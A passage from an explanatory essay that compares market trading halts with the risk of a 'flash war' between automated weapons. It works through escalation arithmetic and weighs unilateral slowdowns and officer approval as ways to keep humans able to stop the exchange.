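Venables's argument is therefore well supported for limits on a company's own agents, but much less so for halting everyone's agents or reversing what they did. Reid and colleagues also take trading halts as their model, but they conclude that the institutions needed to apply them across platforms don't yet exist.

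### Flash wars

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, argues that regulators could respond to market crashes by adding fail-safes because they had authority over all the exchanges, but no one has such authority over a battlefield. He warns of a "flash war", in which opposing automated weapons react to each other so fast that fighting escalates before commanders can stop it.

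The mechanism resembles the pricing loop that produced the $23.7 million book. Suppose each side's system responds to an attack with 1.2 times the force it received. After ten responses, the force has grown to about six times its original level (1.2¹⁰). With a multiplier of 0.9, it would have shrunk to about a third. Real weapons don't follow a single multiplier, but the example shows why a small difference in settings could matter so much. Neither side knows the other's setting, and neither can test its system against the enemy's before a war.

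Almost all the conditions that let exchanges recover are missing here. The two sides hide their data from each other and have no common measure of how serious an attack was, and nobody can reverse a missile strike the way an exchange can cancel trades.

Armed forces could have halts of their own, as a proposal from the University of Pennsylvania suggests. Scharre's point about authority doesn't rule this out, because a halt doesn't always need a referee. The trading agents in Wang and Saxena's experiment stopped together without one, but they all had the same rule and used a price that none of them could hide or fake. Two armies would need a signal that both trusted, and each would have reason to suspect the other of manipulating it.

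A country could also slow its own weapons without waiting for an agreement, for instance by letting them answer a first attack automatically but requiring an officer's approval for anything further. In the example above, if one side held its response to 0.7 times the force it received, the exchange would die down even if the enemy stayed at 1.2, since 0.7 × 1.2 is 0.84. But the enemy might be attacking in earnest, and then a delay of even a few minutes could lead to deaths or a lost battle. Armed forces that expect to fight fast opponents will be under the most pressure to avoid such delays.

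No flash war is on record, so both sides of this argument rest on analogy. New York's slowdown in 2010 and the sterling futures pause in 2016 give a reason for caution about partial halts. A military halt that stopped only one side would leave that side exposed to an opponent still firing, so each would want proof that the other had stopped first.
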